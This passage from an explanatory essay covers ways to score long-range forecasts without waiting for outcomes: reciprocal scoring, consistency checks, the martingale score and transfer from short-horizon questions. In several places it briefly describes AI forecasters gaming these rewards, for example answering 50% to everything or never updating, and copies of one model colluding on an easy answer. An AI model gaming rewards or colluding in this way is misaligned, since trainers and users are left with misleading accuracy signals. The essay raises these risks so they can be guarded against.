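Some outcomes come too late to be used for scoring forecasts, such as how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose rewarding people for predicting one another's forecasts instead. The organizer divides forecasters with strong records into two groups, and each person predicts the median forecast of the other group. Predictions with a smaller squared distance from that median earn larger prizes. If everyone expects the others to research the question carefully and report what they find, each person's best strategy is to do the same.

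Other strategies can be just as stable. In the paper's example, three forecasters win only if they agree. They could all answer 0 without any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and none of them would gain by changing alone. The careful answer becomes the only stable one if everyone knows that at least one forecaster always does the serious modelling, and if careful forecasters would reach the same answer.

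The method can also penalize forecasters for using private knowledge. A forecaster who has read an untranslated article has an incentive to ignore it if the other group won't have seen it. Large groups reduce the problem. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

In a randomized experiment on questions that resolved, people rewarded for predicting each other's forecasts were as accurate as people rewarded for predicting the outcomes. Both groups were more accurate than people with neither incentive. In a second study, during the Covid-19 pandemic, skilled forecasters used the method to rank 13 US policies by their effect on deaths. Karger and colleagues consider the ranking sound in hindsight, though nobody can observe what would have happened without each policy.

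The experiment is good evidence that the method works among people with reputations to protect. It is much less suited to copies of one AI model, which share the same training and so could settle on the same easy answer without communicating. If one copy's search misses an article, the others' searches probably will too. Using models from different companies would help only to the extent that their mistakes differ, and AI judges have turned out to share many mistakes. Recursive forecasting has an advantage here because its last step compares the chain of forecasts with what actually happened.

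### Checking forecasts against one another

Consistency tests need neither an outcome nor a second forecaster. Chandak and colleagues ran them on questions resolving as late as 2028. For example, an airline can't be more likely to be flying on 1 December than to have avoided liquidation by that date. Lee and colleagues describe a test set with ten such rules. They also report that the winner of one Metaculus bot tournament gained from asking about related possibilities together. When a question concerned a fall in GDP in autumn, the bot also considered summer and winter. If consistency were used as a training reward, a model could easily game it, for instance by answering 50% to everything.

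A related test looks at how a forecast changes. A rational forecaster's next probability is on average equal to the current one, a property that mathematicians call a martingale. If a model at 70% could predict that it would be at 80% next month, it should already say 80%. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, measure violations by fitting the line

Δb = β₁ · b + β₀,

where b is the probability a model expresses early in its reasoning and Δb is the change by a later point. The score is the slope β₁, which should be zero. A positive slope means that the model tends to talk itself further into its first opinion. With a slope of 0.05, a starting belief of 0.9 drifts upwards by 0.02 more than a starting belief of 0.5.

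When models reasoned step by step, the slope was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject, including all 18 on forecasting questions. It averaged 0.037 for forecasting and 0.103 for disputes about values. When two copies of a model debated a forecasting question, no slope differed significantly from zero. Combinations with larger violations also had worse Brier scores. Prompts that told the models to defend their first opinion may explain some of that link.

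He et al. tested changes in a model's estimate within one piece of reasoning, not over months of news, and they leave training on the score to future work. If the score were the only reward, a model could get a perfect score by never changing its estimate.

The same mathematics provides a check on recursive forecasting that catches this. In an honest chain, the squared changes add up, on average, to the uncertainty that has disappeared:

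E[Σ(pₜ₊₁ − pₜ)²] = p₀(1 − p₀) − E[p_T(1 − p_T)].

Here p₀ is the first forecast and p_T the latest. For chains that start at 0.70 and run until the outcome, the total should average 0.21. The Calder Air chain totals only 0.08, which is not unusual for a single chain. If many such chains averaged 0.08, then either the forecasts reacted too slowly, as they would if the versions colluded, or 0.70 was the wrong starting point.

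### From short questions to long ones

Trainers could also use only questions that resolve soon and hope that the skill carries over to longer-range ones. Some of it should, because using base rates, discounting repeated rumours and avoiding overconfidence help over any time span. But some mistakes that hardly matter in a one-week forecast become serious in a nine-month one.

Suppose an airline like Calder Air has a 1% chance of failing each week, and a model believes the chance is 0.5%. Its one-week forecast of survival is 99.5% instead of 99%, which adds 0.000025 to its expected Brier score. Over 39 weeks, the true chance of survival is 0.99³⁹, or 68%, while the model's forecast is 0.995³⁹, or 82%. This error adds about 0.02 to the expected score, more than 800 times as much. Detecting the mistake takes about 1,600 one-week questions, compared with about 41 39-week questions.

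These amount to the same evidence, because 41 airlines observed for 39 weeks provide 1,599 airline-weeks. Short questions can therefore replace waiting only if there are many similar cases to observe at once. With 1,600 comparable airlines, one week would be enough. The calculation also assumes that the weekly risk stays constant, and short questions can't reveal a danger that builds slowly, such as a debt due in the eighth month.

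Existing studies train models mostly on questions that resolve soon. Training on them in chronological order prevents later questions from revealing the answers to earlier ones, but *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that it doesn't reproduce the task of predicting events further ahead.

*AlphaBet* helped most with early forecasts, but its training also included early dates, so it did not test transfer from short questions to long ones. To test this directly, researchers could train one copy of an older model on replayed questions lasting up to a month and another on questions lasting up to a year, then compare them on new nine-month questions.

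Human forecasting records offer limited guidance on distant outcomes, because superforecasters built their reputation on questions that could be resolved within a tournament, such as Spanish bond yields during the Greek debt crisis. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) identify slow feedback and the lack of good proxies for long-run outcomes as central obstacles to forecasting the far future. They recommend reciprocal scoring for such questions, but acknowledge that the gains may be modest and may extend only one to five years ahead.
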